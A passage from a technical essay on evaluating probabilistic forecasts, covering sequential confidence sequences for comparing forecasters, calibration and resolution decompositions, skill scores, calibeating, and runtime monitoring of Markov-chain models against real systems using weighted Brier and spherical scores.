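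Henzi and Ziegel still recommend the stronger hypothesis for comparing a new method with an established benchmark, which the new method should beat in at least some situations. They also let the evaluator restrict the comparison to rounds that meet some condition, provided the condition is known when the forecasts are made. For example, an evaluator could test the Sunday forecasts separately.

The two approaches produce different results on real weather forecasts. Both papers compare three ways of correcting rain forecasts made by running a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. One method, isotonic distributional regression, assumes only that a higher raw forecast should mean more rain. The other two are versions of logistic regression, one with an adjustment for the spread of the raw forecasts and one without. The data cover 2007 to 2017 at Brussels, Frankfurt,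 London Heathrow and Zurich, with between 1,128 and 1,809 days of one-day-ahead forecasts at each site.

Choe and Ramdas found, at 90% confidence, that isotonic regression beat the other two methods on average in Brussels, and that full logistic regression beat the simpler version in Frankfurt and Zurich. The other comparisons were inconclusive. In Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's e-process gave strong evidence that isotonic regression had beaten simple logistic regression at some point, but the evidence that it had done so on average was weak. The average is more relevant for an agency choosing one method to use every day.

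The Brussels comparison also shows that a conclusion can depend on its date. Isotonic regression was ahead of the simpler logistic model on average as early as 2012, had no clear lead from late 2012 to late 2015, and regained a clear lead in 2016. The first conclusion could still have been correct when it was made, because the target Dₜ is an average up to time t and can change as new outcomes arrive.

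### Limits of the guarantee

Both forecasters must commit to their probabilities before the outcome. If either can revise a forecast afterwards, the errors no longer average zero given the past, and the martingale argument fails. The scoring range must also be known in advance. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only what has already happened. A forecaster who has been better so far may be worse later, so any claim about the future needs an extra assumption, such as a stable score difference.

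Questions that take a long time to resolve cause a more technical problem. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain three days ahead. By the time Thursday's outcome arrives, they have already issued forecasts for Friday and Saturday, and a storm on Thursday makes errors in the same direction more likely on both days. Each forecast's error still averages zero given what was known when the forecast was made, but it may not average zero given the outcomes that have arrived since, so the running total is no longer a martingale.

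For a delay of three rounds, Choe and Ramdas split the forecasts into three series, each taking every third round (the first has rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on). Within each series, every outcome arrives before the next forecast, so the original argument works. They calculate a p-value for each series, take the harmonic mean and multiply it by e ln h, where h is the delay in rounds. That factor is about 3 for a delay of three rounds and about 9 for thirty. With a delay of thirty, each series also has only a thirtieth of the data. The result is a valid test of a slightly stronger hypothesis than "no better on average", because the hypothesis has to hold within each series. They left a tight confidence sequence for delayed outcomes as an open problem, which is a serious gap for forecasting tournaments, where a question can stay open for months while hundreds of others start and finish.

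Being able to stop at any time also makes a real difference harder to detect, especially in small samples. The normal mixture with ρ = 100 has a half-width above 1 for the first 28 outcomes, so it may rule out nothing. With the settings above, the stitched variance-adaptive half-width can't fall below about 24/t, even for two nearly identical models. A half-width of 0.1 takes at least 237 outcomes, and 0.01 takes at least 2,370.

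With more data, the loss is moderate. Howard and colleagues report that a numerically computed boundary stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary large-sample interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that e-values have lower power than classical tests, although both led to the same conclusions in their weather study. An evaluator who has 50 outcomes and firmly plans to look only once should probably use a fixed-sample interval.

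## What does an average score say about a model?

With enough outcomes, an evaluator can estimate a model's average expected score to two decimal places without knowing whether the model is good. Suppose the average one-term Brier loss is 0.20. If every event had a true probability of either 0.275 or 0.725, a forecaster who knew those probabilities would expect to lose 0.199, so 0.20 is close to the best possible. If every event had a 5% chance, a forecaster who said 0.05 each time would expect to lose about 0.048, and one who said the same number each time would have to say 0.44 to expect a loss of about 0.20.

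The expected score is entropy plus divergence, and separating the two requires knowing the true probabilities. Another way to split an average score requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

### Calibration, resolution and base uncertainty

This split usually carries the name of the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Sort the forecasts into groups, so that all the forecasts in a group have the same value. Group k contains nₖ of the n forecasts, all equal to fₖ, and the event happened in a fraction oₖ of those cases. Let o be the fraction over all n cases, the base rate. Within a group the outcomes average oₖ, so the average of (fₖ − y)² is

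(fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The second part is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. Averaged over the groups, these variances equal the variance of all the outcomes minus the variance between groups. Substituting that gives

average Brier loss = Σ(nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the calibration error, the gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It has a minus sign because more resolution is better. The last term, the base uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes.

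Suppose a model makes 50 forecasts of 0.8, of which 35 come true, and 50 forecasts of 0.2, of which 15 come true. The observed frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, and the base rate is 0.5. Each group misses its frequency by 0.1 and lies 0.2 from the base rate, so the average loss is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Waghmare and Ziegel give the same split for any proper score, with the score's own divergence in place of the squared distance:

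| | Brier (one-term form) | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Average loss | 0.220 | 0.639 |

The model is overconfident. If it had said 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the calibration error would vanish and the Brier loss would be 0.21.

Good calibration alone is worth little. Someone who said 0.5 all 100 times would have no calibration error, but also no resolution, and a loss of 0.25. Someone who said 1 before every event that didn't happen and 0 before every event that did would have the worst possible calibration error, 1, but the highest possible resolution. Swapping their zeros and ones would make every forecast correct. Relabelling a model's forecasts can repair its calibration, but it can't add resolution.

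Murphy's split doesn't measure how much resolution was available, because its three terms are the same in both of these cases. The 50 events forecast at 0.8 may each have had a 70% chance, and the others a 30% chance, so that nobody could expect to beat 0.21. Or perhaps every outcome was already determined, with 35 of those 50 events bound to happen and 15 bound not to, and a better-informed forecaster could have scored 0.

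Small groups also distort the terms. Even if 0.8 and 0.2 were the true probabilities, chance alone would produce an expected calibration error of 0.0032 with 50 events in each group. If a model never gives the same number twice, every group contains one event and the calibration error equals the entire Brier loss. Evaluators therefore pool nearby forecasts into bins, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly. Foster and Hart bound the discrepancy at 2Mδ, where every forecast in a bin lies within δ of the bin's centre and M limits how fast the losses change as the forecast changes.

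### Comparing with a baseline

Dividing the average loss by the base uncertainty puts scores from different sets of questions on one scale. The model's Brier skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.22/0.25 = 0.12. Subtracting its calibration error from its resolution and dividing the result by the base uncertainty gives the same score. An average loss of 0.20 gives a skill score of 0.20 when the base rate is 0.5, about 0.01 when it is 0.28, and −3.2 when it is 0.05.

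A skill score is only as informative as its baseline. Suppose half the forecasts are for a desert where it rains on 10% of days and half are for a rainforest where it rains on 90%. The overall base rate is 0.5. Someone who always says 0.1 for the desert and 0.9 for the rainforest loses 0.09 on average and has a skill of 0.64, without ever looking at a weather map. Against each place's own base rate, their skill is zero. The baseline should include whatever anyone could know for free. (Tests of AI forecasters adjust for the difficulty of questions for a related reason.)

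### Should a perfect model score zero?

d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, argue that researchers shouldn't use scoring rules to report a model's performance at all, though they have no quarrel with using them to train one. Their subject is models of how people behave in experiments, where many participants face the same choice.

In their example, ten people choose between defecting and cooperating, and six defect. A model that predicted a 60% chance of defection fits the data perfectly, yet its full Brier loss is 0.48. The researcher can't tell from that number that there is no room for improvement. When the researcher repeats the experiment with ten other people, nine defect. The same prediction is now clearly wrong, but its loss falls to 0.36.

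They require a loss to meet five conditions. If one prediction is at least as close as another to the observed frequency of every action, and closer for some, it must get the lower loss. The same must hold on average when predictions are compared with the true probabilities. The loss may depend only on the observed frequencies, not on the number or order of the observations. If the prediction stays fixed and the observed frequencies move towards it, the loss must fall. A prediction that matches the observed frequencies exactly must have a loss of zero.

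No scoring rule can meet all five. A scoring rule scores each observation separately, as if it were the whole dataset, and the perfect prediction for a single observation is certainty. If a certain prediction that comes true has zero loss, any hedged prediction must have a positive loss on every observation, so its average loss can't be zero. The average loss is also linear in the observed frequencies, so it is lowest at an extreme. For example, a model that predicts 60% defection gets its lowest Brier loss, 0.32, when everybody defects.

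They instead recommend the squared error between the prediction and the observed frequencies, Σ(fⱼ − oⱼ)², where oⱼ is now the frequency of action j. It gives 0 for the first group and 0.18 for the second. The squared error belongs to a family of measures, each defined by a curve b that bends upwards and has a bounded slope. For each action, a tangent to b is drawn at the predicted probability, and the height of b above that tangent is measured at the observed frequency. The measure is the sum of these heights over the actions. Setting b(x) = x² gives the squared error.

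The bound on the slope of b matters because, without it, a nearly correct model can get the same loss as a hopeless one. With b(x) = x ln x, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, but the slope of b is infinite at zero. Suppose 1%, 19% and 80% of people choose three actions. A model that predicts (0, 0.2, 0.8) is nearly right and one that predicts (0, 1, 0) is hopeless, but both have an infinite loss. Their squared errors are 0.0002 and 1.30. This problem is common because classical economic theories often give some actions zero probability.

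How much of the objection survives if we keep the Brier score and subtract a baseline? It depends on the baseline. The full Brier loss exceeds the squared error by 1 − Σoⱼ², the entropy of the data, which has nothing to do with the model. Subtracting it turns one measure into the other, so the two always agree on the gap between two models tested on the same data, as d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed baseline does much less:

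| Measure for the 60% prediction | Six of ten defect | Nine of ten defect |
|---|---|---|
| Full Brier loss | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Skill against a 50/50 forecast | 4% | 28% |
| Brier loss minus the entropy of the data | 0 | 0.18 |
| Share of the possible improvement on 50/50 | 100% | 44% |

The ordinary skill score still has the original fault, giving the perfect fit 4% and the poor one 28%. The measure in the last row avoids this because it also uses the best attainable loss. It follows "completeness", which Fudenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022 for whole classes of models. Completeness is 0% for a baseline and 100% for the best possible performance on held-out data.

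The objection is right about reporting, but its remedy needs repeated observations of the same situation, and a particular Tuesday happens only once. With a single outcome, the observed frequency is 0 or 1, the entropy of the data is zero, and the squared error equals the Brier loss. d'Eon and colleagues give rain forecasts as an example where their demands about interpretation have little force.

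A loss of zero can also mislead when there are repeated observations, because it means the predictions match the sample frequencies, which may differ from the true probabilities. If the true probability of defecting is 2/3, a model that predicts 2/3 has an expected squared error of 0.044 with ten participants and 0.00044 with a thousand. An evaluator can subtract an estimate of this noise, (1 − Σoⱼ²)/(n − 1), but a good model may then have a negative loss. I'd be wary of any loss reported without the sample size.

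### When two proper scores disagree

Two strictly proper scores can rank the same wrong forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.05, and one model forecasts 0.001 while another forecasts 0.15. The first model does better on the Brier score, with a one-term divergence of 0.0024 against 0.010 for the second, but worse on the log score, with a divergence of about 0.148 against 0.051.

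The disagreement is about whose decisions count. Suppose protection costs t and an unprotected flood costs 1, so people should buy protection when t is below 0.05. People with a t between 0.001 and 0.05 who trust the forecast of 0.001 don't buy protection when they should. At t = 0.02, this costs them 0.03 per event on average. People with a t between 0.05 and 0.15 who trust the forecast of 0.15 buy protection that isn't worth its price, which costs them an average of 0.05 per event at t = 0.10. People with a t of 0.30 correctly go without protection under either forecast.

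The second model misleads people over a range about twice as wide, which counts against it under the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. The log score's weight is about 200 at t = 0.005 and 11 at t = 0.10, so it gives far more weight to the people whom the first model leaves exposed. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the log score as averaging regret evenly over the log-odds of t, so thresholds between odds of 1:1,000 and 1:100 get as much total weight as those between 1:10 and 1:1.

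*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasts into one, checks this weighting numerically. For a simple average of the forecasts, the weighted sum of extra losses over all thresholds is 0.0891 bits per round. In a betting run, the average falls short of an ideal forecaster by the same amount.

Choosing a score means choosing which decisions to evaluate the model on, even if the choice is made by habit. *A Consequentialist Critique* notes that developers often train models with a proper score and then choose the final one by a metric with a single fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the flood forecasts of 0.001 and 0.15 score the same as the true probability.

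### Fitting a score to its use

An evaluator who knows what the forecasts are for can directly score the decisions people make with them. If people act optimally on a forecast, their loss is a proper score, because no forecast leads to better decisions on average than the true distribution. Foster and Hart note that, conversely, every proper score is the loss from some decision problem, even if that problem is only choosing which forecast to announce.

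Running the real decision process for every candidate model can be slow and expensive, though. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, propose learning a substitute score that is easier to compute. They start from the continuous ranked probability score with a weight on each threshold, and train a neural network to choose the weights so that the score tracks the value of the resulting decisions. For a river authority that acts only when the water passes 4 metres, most of the weight would end up around 4 metres. The fitting can change how much each error counts, but positive weights keep the score strictly proper, so forecasters still get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

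Applying a nonlinear function to a proper loss can make it improper. For example, the square root of the one-term Brier loss is the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. Shahroudi and colleagues consider stretching the outcome scale, in both the forecast and the result, and then transforming the loss. They state that the new loss is proper only if the stretching is one-to-one and the transformation of the loss is a positive multiple plus a constant. This claim is too strong for yes/no events, where the one-term Brier and spherical losses both depend only on the probability given to what happened. Each is therefore a nonlinear function of the other, yet both are strictly proper.

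They also prove that stretching the scale can turn one weighted score of this type into any other, if both use positive weights with the same total. Stretching can't turn the log score into the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast spread evenly between 0 and 1, the log loss is zero wherever the outcome falls in that range, while the CRPS loss ranges from 1/12 in the middle to 1/3 at the ends.

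Weights fitted to one user's decisions suit that user, but a weather service has thousands of users with different costs, and Shahroudi and colleagues say nobody can anticipate them all. It would be safer to publish results under several scores and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### Repairing calibration while outcomes arrive

The overconfident model above could have cut its loss from 0.22 to 0.21 by forecasting 0.7 instead of 0.8 and 0.3 instead of 0.2. This correction is easy to see afterwards, and Foster and Hart ask whether someone can get the same benefit in real time, whatever the outcomes. They define "calibeating" a forecaster as achieving an average loss no higher than that forecaster's average loss minus its calibration error, apart from a term that vanishes with time.

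One very simple method is to replace each forecast of, for example, 0.8 with the frequency with which the event has happened on earlier occasions when the original forecaster said 0.8. For the one-term Brier score, the shortfall after t outcomes is provably at most B(ln t + 1)/t, where B is the number of different forecasts the forecaster uses. This holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the shortfall as large as possible. With two different forecasts, the limit is 0.11 after 100 outcomes and 0.002 after 10,000.

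The added loss is typically smaller, but not negligible. Suppose the events are independent, those forecast at 0.8 and 0.2 have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the method copies the original forecast the first time each value appears. After 100 outcomes, the method's expected average loss is 0.229, worse than the original forecasts' 0.22, because early frequencies based on two or three events are worse forecasts than the overconfident model's. The two losses are equal after about 225 outcomes, and the method's falls to 0.213 after 1,000.

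Although scores can disagree, a repair that drives the Brier calibration error to zero does the same for the calibration error under every bounded proper score. Foster and Hart show that the error under such a score is at most M times the square root of the Brier calibration error (in the full form), where M measures the score's range. The square root makes this bound loose at any given moment. When M is 1, a Brier calibration error of 0.02 allows an error of up to about 0.14 under the other score.

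The calibration error under a decision-based score equals the decision-maker's regret. For example, someone who buys protection whenever the forecast exceeds 0.75 will buy it every time the forecast is 0.8. Because the real frequency is 0.7, they lose 0.05 per event on average. Once the forecasts are calibrated, nobody with bounded stakes could have done better by consistently treating a forecast of 0.8 as some other number.

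Calibeating doesn't carry over as easily. In Foster and Hart's example, one forecaster says 0.2 five times, and one of those events happens, then says 0.8 five times, and four happen. Another forecaster says 1 twice and 0 twice, correctly each time, and 0.5 for the other six events, of which three happen. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster has the better full Brier score, 0.30 against 0.32, but the first has the better spherical score, 0.1754 against 0.1757 (lower is better for both). Proper scores can rank perfectly calibrated forecasters differently because they weight resolution differently.

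The second forecaster also missed information that the first one's forecasts contained. When the second said 0.5, the event never happened if the first said 0.2 and always happened if the first said 0.8, so someone who used both forecasts could have predicted all ten events correctly. Foster and Hart therefore set a stricter requirement, which they call complete calibeating: the new forecasts must be calibrated within every combination of the old forecast and the new one. They prove that this works for all bounded proper scores at once. It also means that no decision-maker with bounded stakes could gain by consulting the old forecasts as well as the new ones.

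The simple running frequency doesn't achieve this. Suppose an event alternates between not happening and happening, starting with not happening, while the original forecaster always gives the same forecast. Someone who bets on the event whenever the running frequency is at least 0.5 is wrong every time, whereas always betting the same way would be right half the time. The running frequency is safe only for scores that change smoothly with the forecast, such as the Brier score but not the zero-one score. The method that covers every bounded score runs a separate calibration procedure for each value of the original forecast and picks new forecasts partly at random from a grid of permitted values. Its loss can stay above the target by an amount that depends on the grid's spacing.

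Both methods extend to several original forecasters by treating each combination of their forecasts as a separate group. But three forecasters who each use ten values can produce up to 1,000 combinations, and the method has to learn a frequency for each. Neither method can add information that the original forecasts lack. If the original forecaster says 0.5 every day, there is only one group, and the running frequency can only estimate the base rate.

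## How does a score show whether a model matches the system it describes?

Scoring rules can also test models built for purposes other than forecasting. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of a system and prove that the model meets a specification, such as a robot staying out of a dangerous area with a probability of at least 0.9. The proof applies only to the model, so if the real robot's wheels slip more often than the model assumes, the true probability could be far below 0.9 even though the proof is correct.

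*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model while the system runs. At each step, a program called a monitor uses the model to predict the system's next state, observes the state that occurs, and scores the prediction. "Alignment" here refers to how closely the model's predicted distributions match the system's real ones, not to goals.

Other researchers verify a whole range of models, so that the proof holds if the true probabilities lie anywhere in the range. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a range learned from data can still exclude the true probabilities if the data are unrepresentative, especially if they come from a simulator. They cite earlier monitors that detect mismatches between a model and reality, but these are for deterministic systems, where one wrong prediction shows that the model is wrong. A single outcome can't refute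 a probabilistic model unless the model gave that outcome a probability of zero.

### What the monitor estimates

The models are usually Markov chains. A Markov chain has a set of states, and the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions in each state. Fixing a policy for choosing actions turns it into a Markov chain.

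The real system doesn't have to be a Markov chain. Its probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far, and they may change over time. This gives scoring an advantage over counting how often the system moves from one state to another, because those frequencies estimate a fixed probability only if one exists.

At each step, the model predicts a distribution, and then a state occurs according to the system's true distribution. The observed history lists the predictions and states, while the hidden history lists the predictions and the true distributions, which nobody sees. An alignment score is any function that turns the hidden history into a number. A monitor computes an interval from the observed history at each step, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its intervals must contain the alignment score for their step.

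The simplest alignment score is the average expected score of the predictions so far. The monitor's intervals for this average form a confidence sequence of the kind Choe and Ramdas built to compare forecasters. The score must therefore be bounded, and the system's true distribution must be fixed before the model makes its prediction.

### The average monitor, step by step

The monitor starts with t = 0, an average Ê = 0, a variance count N = 1, and the score's range σ, which is 2 for the full Brier score and 1 for the spherical score. Each time the system moves, the monitor does the following:

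1. It scores the model's prediction against the new state. Call the result s.
2. It adds 1 to t.
3. It adds (s − Ê)² to N, using the average from before this step.
4. It changes the average to ((t − 1)Ê + s)/t.
5. It calculates g = 2 ln(π(ln N + 1)/√6) + ln(2/δ).
6. It calculates the half-width ε = (√(2.13Ng + 1.76σ²g²) + 1.33σg)/t and reports the interval from Ê − ε to Ê + ε.

The last two steps apply the stitched boundary with η = e, s = 2 and m = 1. The monitor stores only three numbers, t, Ê and N, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

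Steps 4 and 5 correct what look like two misprints. In step 5, the published formula has ln N where the version above has ln N + 1. The general formula that Howard and colleagues prove contains ln(ηv/m), which equals ln v + 1 when η = e and m = 1, so the published formula seems to be missing the "+1". Without it, the monitor takes the logarithm of zero whenever N = 1, which happens at the first step if the model correctly predicts the next state with certainty. When N is slightly above 1, g can be negative, and so can the half-width. The omission matters less as N grows.

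The published update in step 4 is (1/t)·(t − 1)·Ê + s. It lacks the brackets that would also divide s by t, so anyone who coded it literally would add the whole score at every step. For the coin in the next example, the "average" would be about 290 after 1,000 tosses, although no score can exceed 2.

### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.35, but the model's forecast is 0.6. The full Brier loss is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 for heads and 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 for tails, so the average expected score is 0.35 × 0.32 + 0.65 × 0.72 = 0.58. The variance of the loss is 0.0364, which makes N about 36 after 1,000 tosses. With δ = 0.05, g is about 7.2 and the half-width is 0.050, compared with 0.047 from the formula as printed. A typical interval runs from 0.53 to 0.63.

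The monitor can detect that the model is wrong without using the 0.35. If a model gives the true probability p, its expected score is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. So once the whole interval lies above 0.5, the model can't have given the true probability at every toss. For this coin, that takes about 550 tosses.

A sharper test uses the model's own predictions. If 0.6 were correct, the expected score would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so any interval that excludes 0.48 shows a mismatch. This takes about 420 tosses. The difference is larger for other models of the same coin:

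| Model's probability of heads | Expected score if the model were right | Real expected score | Half-width after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.099 |

The models that predict 0.1 and 0.6 are equally far from the truth, so they have the same expected score. The 0.1 model's interval is wider and still includes 0.5 after 1,000 tosses. But the whole interval is far above 0.18, so the mismatch is obvious.

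The model that always predicts 0.5 loses 0.5 whatever happens, so its average score can never show that it is wrong. Errors can also cancel out. If the coin's true probability alternates between 0.35 and 0.85, the model that predicts 0.6 has expected scores of 0.58 and 0.38, which average exactly 0.48, the score expected if 0.6 were correct. An interval that excludes the expected score is strong evidence that the model is wrong. Because of cases like these two, an interval that contains it is only weak evidence that the model is right.

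### Comparing the model with a reference

An average score means little without something to compare it with, so Henzinger and colleagues add a differential monitor. It runs the same steps on the difference between the model's score and a reference model's score, which has twice the range of a single score. An interval entirely below zero means that the model has been better aligned than the reference on average so far, and one entirely above zero means that the reference has been better aligned.

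The reference might be an older model that engineers trust but consider too cautious. When they have no such model, they can use a uniform one. A "black-box" reference gives every state the same probability. A "gray-box" reference gives the same probability to every state that can come next, and zero to the rest.

The differential monitor is a poor way to compare a model with a uniform reference, though. With n states, that reference has a Brier loss of exactly 1 − 1/n at every step, whichever state occurs, so an engineer can check whether the average monitor's interval lies above or below that number. For the coin, the 0.6 model's expected loss is 0.08 higher than the uniform model's. The average monitor detects this after about 550 tosses, but the differential monitor needs about 1,050 because its range is twice as wide. The differential monitor is more useful when the reference's score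 varies by chance, since much of that variation cancels in the difference.

### Experiments on benchmark chains

PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models, comes with a widely used set of benchmark chains. Henzinger and colleagues used eight of these chains as their "real" systems. They gave every state a 0.01 probability of returning to the start so that a run could never get stuck in one part of the chain.

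They then made two inaccurate versions of each chain. For one, they added random noise of up to ±0.05 to every transition probability, and for the other, they replaced each non-zero probability with its reciprocal. They rescaled the results to add up to 1. They compared each model with four references (they give the number as three but list four): the true chain, the gray-box and black-box models, and an "expert" model halfway between the true chain and the gray-box model. They ran each comparison five times, for 1,000 steps each time.

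The monitor rejected the inverted model in all 32 comparisons, after an average of 29 to 78 steps. Even the black-box reference scored better than the inverted model. This was an easy test, because inversion turns the rare return to the start into the model's main prediction. Suppose a state leads to each of two others with probability 0.495 and back to the start with probability 0.01. The reciprocals are about 2, 2 and 100, so the inverted model gives the return a probability of about 96%, when it actually happens 1% of the time.

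The noisy model produced a wider range of results. The table gives the average number of steps until the monitor reached a decision, and which of the two it found better:

| Chain | True chain | Expert | Gray box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brp (16,2) | 71, reference | 73, reference | 175, model | 236, model |
| Conditional | Undecided | 479, model | 113, model | 73, model |
| Crowds (4,3) | 105, reference | 105, reference | 169, reference | 289, model |
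| Crowds (5,5) | 99, reference | 101, reference | 127, reference | Undecided |
| Die | Undecided | 540, model | 120, model | 63, model |
| Leader (3,5) | 85, reference | 95, reference | 351, reference | 125, model |
| Nand (5,2) | 84, reference | 80, reference | 131, reference | 562, model |
| Quantiles | Undecided | 526, model | 129, model | 82, model |

Sixty of the 64 comparisons reached a decision within 1,000 steps. In three of the other four, the monitor couldn't distinguish the noisy model from the true chain.

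These decisions are consistent with the known order of the references. Under the Brier score, if a state has k possible successors out of n states, the gray-box model's divergence is lower than the black-box model's by 1/k − 1/n. A model that beats the gray box must therefore also beat the black box, as every such model in the table does. The expert model is half as far from the truth as the gray-box model, so its divergence is a quarter as large.

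Noise of at most 0.05 ruins some models and barely affects others, probably because the chains differ in size. The noise also applies to impossible transitions, where negative values become zero, so each impossible transition gains 0.0125 on average. In a chain with 1,000 states, these gains add up to about 12.5 for the transitions from each state. After rescaling, the model gives more than 90% of its probability to impossible transitions. The chain called Die, which simulates a die roll with coin tosses, has only 13 states, and the same noise shifts about 11% of the probability to impossible transitions.

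One of the nine kinds of corruption tested in an appendix exposes a weakness of the method. It raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales, which makes the model overconfident. The monitor failed to distinguish this model from the true chain within 1,000 steps on any of the eight benchmarks. In the die chain, the coin tosses stay even, so the main effect is on the return to the start, whose probability falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12 million. The return occurs roughly ten times in a run, but the error raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.00015, compared with about 0.107 under the log score.

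### Speed and the choice of score

The monitor is fast enough for many systems. On an Apple M2 Pro laptop chip, one step with the Brier score took about 197 microseconds for 10 possible next states and 259 microseconds for a million. The time to calculate a score should grow in proportion to the number of states, but at these sizes other work took most of the time.

The choice between the Brier and spherical scores matters more when there are many possible next states than it does for a coin. One of the paper's test systems has 100 possible next values that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A perfect model has an expected Brier loss of about 0.944, and a model with the right shape in completely the wrong place has an expected loss of about 1.056. The difference is less than 6% of the Brier score's range. The same two models differ by about 24% of the spherical score's range.

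This affects how small a mismatch the monitor can detect. After 1,000 steps with a perfect model, the corrected formula gives a half-width of about 0.031 for the Brier score, more than a quarter of the gap between the scores of a perfect model and a hopeless one. The half-width for the spherical score is about 0.023, a tenth of the corresponding gap. The spherical score is therefore probably the better choice for a model that spreads its predictions over many states.

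### Giving some mistakes more weight

The average monitor treats all mistakes alike, but an engineer usually wants to know whether one particular proof still holds. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a bank that grants or refuses loans to applicants from groups A and B, whose borrowers then repay or default. The chance of getting a loan is 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The property of interest is the difference, 0.3, so only the predictions made in states A and B matter.

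In the experiment, the model gets those two states right but reverses the probabilities of who applies and who repays. It gives group A a 0.2 chance of being the next applicant when the true probability is 0.8, which adds 0.72 to the expected Brier loss at that step. The average monitor clearly detects the mismatch. A weighted monitor that gives predictions in A and B a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 correctly finds no mismatch for this property. Its interval shrinks more slowly because fewer steps count.

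The weighted monitor divides by the total weight so far instead of the number of steps. The printed algorithm still updates the average with t − 1, but it should subtract the current step's weight instead of 1. A run of the bank example also starts in a state with zero weight, so the monitor must wait for the first applicant to avoid dividing by zero.

Sometimes the engineer cares about which wrong outcome occurs. In another of the paper's examples, the model has a safe set of states, s₃, s₅ and s₆, with no transitions out of it. Under the model, a system starting in s₁ has a 0.9 probability of staying safe forever. The real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One goes from s₆ to s₅, which is harmless because both are in the safe set. The other goes from s₆ to s₂, outside the safe set, from where the system can reach an unsafe state. Because the system will keep getting chances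 to do so, its true probability of staying safe forever is 0.

To make the monitor more sensitive to the dangerous transition, Henzinger and colleagues give a weight of 1 to outcomes that leave the safe set and 0.05 to all others. They multiply each predicted probability by its outcome's weight, rescale the results to add up to 1, compute the Brier score, and multiply it by the weight of the outcome that occurred.

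Suppose the model predicts that the system always goes from s₆ to s₃, while the real system goes from s₆ to s₃ with probability 0.8 and to s₅ and s₂ with probability 0.1 each. (The description of the experiment assigns these probabilities to the model, apparently by mistake.) The divergence is 0.06 under the ordinary Brier score and 0.145 under the weighted one. If the real system instead went to s₅ with probability 0.2 and never to s₂, the ordinary divergence would rise to 0.08, but the weighted one would fall to 0.004. In the experiment, the weighted monitor distinguished the model from the real system earlier than the average monitor did, although its interval again shrank more slowly.

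### What an outcome-weighted score can miss

The rescaling comes from *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016). It is needed because multiplying a proper score by a weight can make it improper. Suppose an engineer cares only about leaks in a boiler and ignores the score whenever there is no leak. A forecaster then does best by always predicting a leak, since false alarms are not penalized. Holzmann and Klar prove that a proper score stays proper if the forecast is first rescaled to the weighted outcomes.

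The rescaling has its own drawback, because it discards the total probability of the outcomes that matter. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.97 for no leak, 0.02 for a minor leak and 0.01 for a major one. A model that gives the two kinds of leak probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 understates the danger a hundredfold. But if each kind of leak has a weight of 1 and "no leak" has a weight of 0, the true distribution and the model both rescale to 2/3 and 1/3, so they get the same score. The score depends only on the ratio between the leak probabilities. If just one outcome has a positive weight, every model that gives it a positive probability gets the same score, because that probability always rescales to 1.

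Holzmann and Klar remedy this by adding a strictly proper score for the yes/no question of whether the outcome falls in the region of interest. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) gives the Brier and log scores as natural choices for this second part. The monitor needs a bounded score, and only the Brier score is bounded, but it changes very little in response to errors in small probabilities. In the boiler example, the added one-term Brier score penalises the model by only 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.109 for the log score.

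The weights in the unsafe-state example avoid this problem because none of them is zero. If every outcome has a positive weight, two forecasts that agree after rescaling must be proportional everywhere, and since both add up to 1, they are identical. Replacing the 0.05 with 0 would stop the monitor from checking how likely the danger is, even though it would seem to focus more sharply on danger. Giving whole predictions zero weight, as in the bank example, does not cause this problem.

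For numerical outcomes, a weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does not always need the extra part. Holzmann and Klar show that if the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the weighted CRPS depends only on the forecast above the threshold and is lowest on average only when that part of the forecast is correct. But if the weight covers only an interval, the score can also depend on the forecast outside it.

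Some statisticians doubt that weighted scores are worth using. Lerch and colleagues found no systematic improvement in simulations when they used such scores to compare two wrong forecasts. Holzmann and Klar reply that the forecasts in those simulations were all correct outside the region of interest, so ignoring that part couldn't help. Weighted scores help when a forecast is good in the region of interest and bad elsewhere, like the bank model, because an ordinary score could reject it in favour of a forecast that is worse in that region.

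### Limits of the verdict

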